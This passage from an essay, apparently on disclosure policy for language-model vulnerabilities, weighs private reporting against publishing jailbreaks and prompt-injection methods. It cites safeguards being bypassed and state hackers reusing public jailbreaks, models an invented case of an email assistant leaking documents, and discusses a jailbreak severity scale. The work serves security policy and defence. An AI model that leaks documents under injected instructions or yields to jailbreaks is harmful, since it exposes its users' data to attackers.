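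Outsiders also need details to check whether a fix works. Cattell and colleagues note that users of a hosted model often can't tell which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a problem after the developer has repaired it. If only the developer has the details, the public has to trust its judgement of both the danger and the repair. Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel to settle disputes. Such a panel could examine a dangerous method in confidence and help check a particular repair, but it couldn't replace the many researchers who might try a published method on other systems.

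The best argument for restraint is that fixes for language models are often incomplete. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (December 2025) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested, although the safeguards had improved. Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Waiting for a perfect fix could therefore mean never publishing. Because such a weakness lasts, customers need to know about it, but they can usually protect themselves with a description of the danger rather than a working attack.

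Attackers also copy what they find. State-backed hackers, for example, pasted public jailbreaks into Gemini. Google says those attempts failed, but old techniques can still be useful when combined. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Withholding one more prompt would not have prevented this, but withholding a program that tries the combinations automatically might stop at least those attackers who couldn't write one.

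The possibility of severe harm is a reason for more caution, because a later fix can't undo a successful attack. But permanent secrecy is also dangerous, because governments and customers may believe that a safeguard works when the developer knows it doesn't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent organisation notify affected companies and governments at the same time, set a limited period of silence, and later publish figures on how long fixes took. This would keep the method private without hiding the developer's record. It would depend on companies agreeing to take part, and those that ignore emails today may not.

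### One invented disclosure

A rough calculation shows how the choice depends on the facts. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make an email assistant leak documents, and a few criminals already know of it. Together they make 50 attempts a month, and 20% succeed. If nothing changes, 120 attacks will succeed in a year.

In this hypothetical example, publishing the finding alone raises attempts to 100 a month, publishing the method raises them to 200, and the developer acts faster under pressure. The last three columns give the number of successful attacks in the first year, calculated as attempts multiplied by success rate.

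| Choice | Attempts a month | Months until the fix | Good fix (1% of attempts still succeed) | Weak fix (5% still succeed) | No fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the developer only | 50 | 6 | 63 | 75 | 120 |
| Publish the finding without the means | 100 | 2 | 50 | 90 | 240 |
| Publish in full after three months | 50, then 200 | 3 | 48 | 120 | 390 |
| Publish in full at once | 200 | 1 | 62 | 150 | 480 |

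On these assumptions, full publication after three months leads to the fewest successful attacks if the fix leaves a success rate below 1.25%, because the deadline makes the developer act before most attackers hear of the method. Publishing the finding without the method is best between 1.25% and about 2.9%. Above that, it is best to tell only the developer, because the extra attempts that publication would bring outweigh the benefit of an earlier repair.

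The "no fix" column could apply to an attack on a model that people have already downloaded. Publicizing such an attack only leads to more attempts, unless owners respond by limiting what their assistants can do.

The developer's speed matters as much as the quality of the fix, because pressure doesn't help when the developer is already moving quickly. If the developer would install the good fix within a month of a private report, telling only the developer would lead to about 16 successful attacks, compared with 29 if the researcher also published the method after three months.

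The chance that others will rediscover an attack is a reason to publish it. If other criminals would have found the method independently after three months, attempts would have risen to 200 even without publication. With the slow developer and the good fix, private reporting would then lead to 162 successful attacks, while publication after three months would still lead to 48. This is why Anthropic's prediction that others would soon find its jailbreak was important to its decision.

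These totals cover one product. A competitor with the same flaw, facing the same number of attacks, would suffer 120 successful attacks in the year if it never heard of the flaw. If it learned of the flaw from the publication after three months and installed a good fix a month later, it would suffer 86. If somebody told it privately at the start and it fixed the flaw within a month, it would suffer about 16, provided nobody published the method that year.

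If every successful attack does the same harm, severity doesn't change how the choices rank, because it multiplies all the totals equally. Severity still matters because the estimates could be wrong, and a mistake is worse when the harm is grave. Publicity may also attract people who want to do worse things than the criminals who already know the method.

Anthropic's draft scale is a useful guide for a finder judging how severe a jailbreak is. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily an attacker can find it. A public technique gets the full score for ease of finding, so publication can raise a jailbreak's rating. But a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores, and publishing it should do little harm.

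The scale also allows a higher rating for a jailbreak that is unlikely to be fixed soon. If such a jailbreak would give an attacker substantial new help, the finder should tell every affected developer and the relevant government agency, and warn customers who need to protect themselves. The method should stay private until somebody has a working fix.
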